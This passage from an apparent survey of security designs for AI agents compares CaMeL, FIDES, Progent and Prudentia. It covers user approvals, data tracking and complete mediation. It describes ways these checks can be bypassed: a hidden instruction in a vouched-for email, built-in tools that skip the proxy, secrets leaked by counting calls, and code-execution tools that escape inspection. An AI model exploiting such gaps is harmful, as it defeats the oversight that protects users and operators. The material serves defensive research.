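All these designs sometimes rely on a person to approve an action, and Beurer-Kellner and colleagues note that tired or overloaded people may approve unsafe ones. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) reply in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* that many current products already ask for approval before every consequential action. An agent that tracks its data needs to ask only when a call breaks a rule or the software can't tell whether it does.

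They measure the share of tasks an agent completes with at most *k* approvals. Earlier tests set *k* to zero for the protected agent but compared it with an unprotected agent that acted as if someone had approved everything. This comparison makes the protected agent look worse than it would in a product that lets users approve actions. On AgentDojo, even basic data tracking reduced approvals by a factor of up to 1.5 without lowering the completion rate.

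The researchers' own agent, Prudentia, takes the rules into account when it plans. It needed up to 1.9 times fewer approvals than FIDES. It can also ask the user to vouch for a text instead of approving each action that follows from it, so an email that lists ten jobs requires one answer rather than ten.

That one answer carries more risk, because a hidden instruction in the email would then count as trusted for everything the agent does next. Saltzer and Schroeder distrusted remembered checks for a similar reason. The experiments count requests and assume the user would approve them, so they don't show whether people read requests more carefully when there are fewer. Progent also rarely asks for approval, needing it for only 6% of its policy changes on AgentDojo, but that figure doesn't show whether people read the requests more carefully either.

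### Harmful answers and tools outside the check

An agent can do harm without calling a tool, such as by giving dangerous advice or repeating a hostile instruction from a document. Shi and colleagues exclude attacks on text from Progent's scope. FIDES by default treats a reply to the user as inconsequential, though Costa and colleagues say it could apply its rules to replies too. That would help enforce a rule about who may read certain data, because the labels record who may read it. But whether advice is dangerous depends on its meaning, so an operator would still need a classifier such as Anthropic's, which makes occasional mistakes.

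A checker also can't stop a call that it never receives. Progent can run as a proxy, a separate program between the agent and its outside tools. This requires no change to the agent's code, but calls to the agent's built-in tools bypass the proxy. Developers can cover those tools by adding Progent to the agent itself, which takes a few lines of code. CaMeL and FIDES avoid part of this problem because their own software runs the tools, but a company has to rebuild its agent around them and make sure the agent has no other way to act.

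### Where every action meets a check

CaMeL and FIDES achieve complete mediation for tool calls that go through their software. The model can't skip the check, which covers both the call and the recorded origin of its data. With several agents, CaMeL preserves this protection only if instructions and data have separate inputs. Progent achieves complete mediation for the tools connected to it, but only for rules about a call's name and arguments.

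None of the three fully controls what an observer can infer from an agent's behaviour. If a program calls a public website once for each unit of a secret number, the website's owner can learn the number by counting the visits, even though no call contains it. Tallam and Miller suggest limiting such loops or combining the calls. Costa and colleagues accept leaks through the choice and order of calls because a strict ban would block too many ordinary tasks.

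The action selector achieves complete mediation if its fixed actions are the only ones the software can carry out. The other patterns achieve it only for actions their developers route through the restricted part. The Rule of Two doesn't check individual actions unless a person approves each one. It works more like deleting the spreadsheet in the salary example, since it removes a path instead of checking each use of it.

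A general tool for running code weakens all these guarantees. The checker inspects one call that starts a program, but that program may then open files and connect to other computers without making another tool call. A developer can replace the tool with narrower ones whose calls the checker can evaluate, or run the program in an operating-system sandbox.
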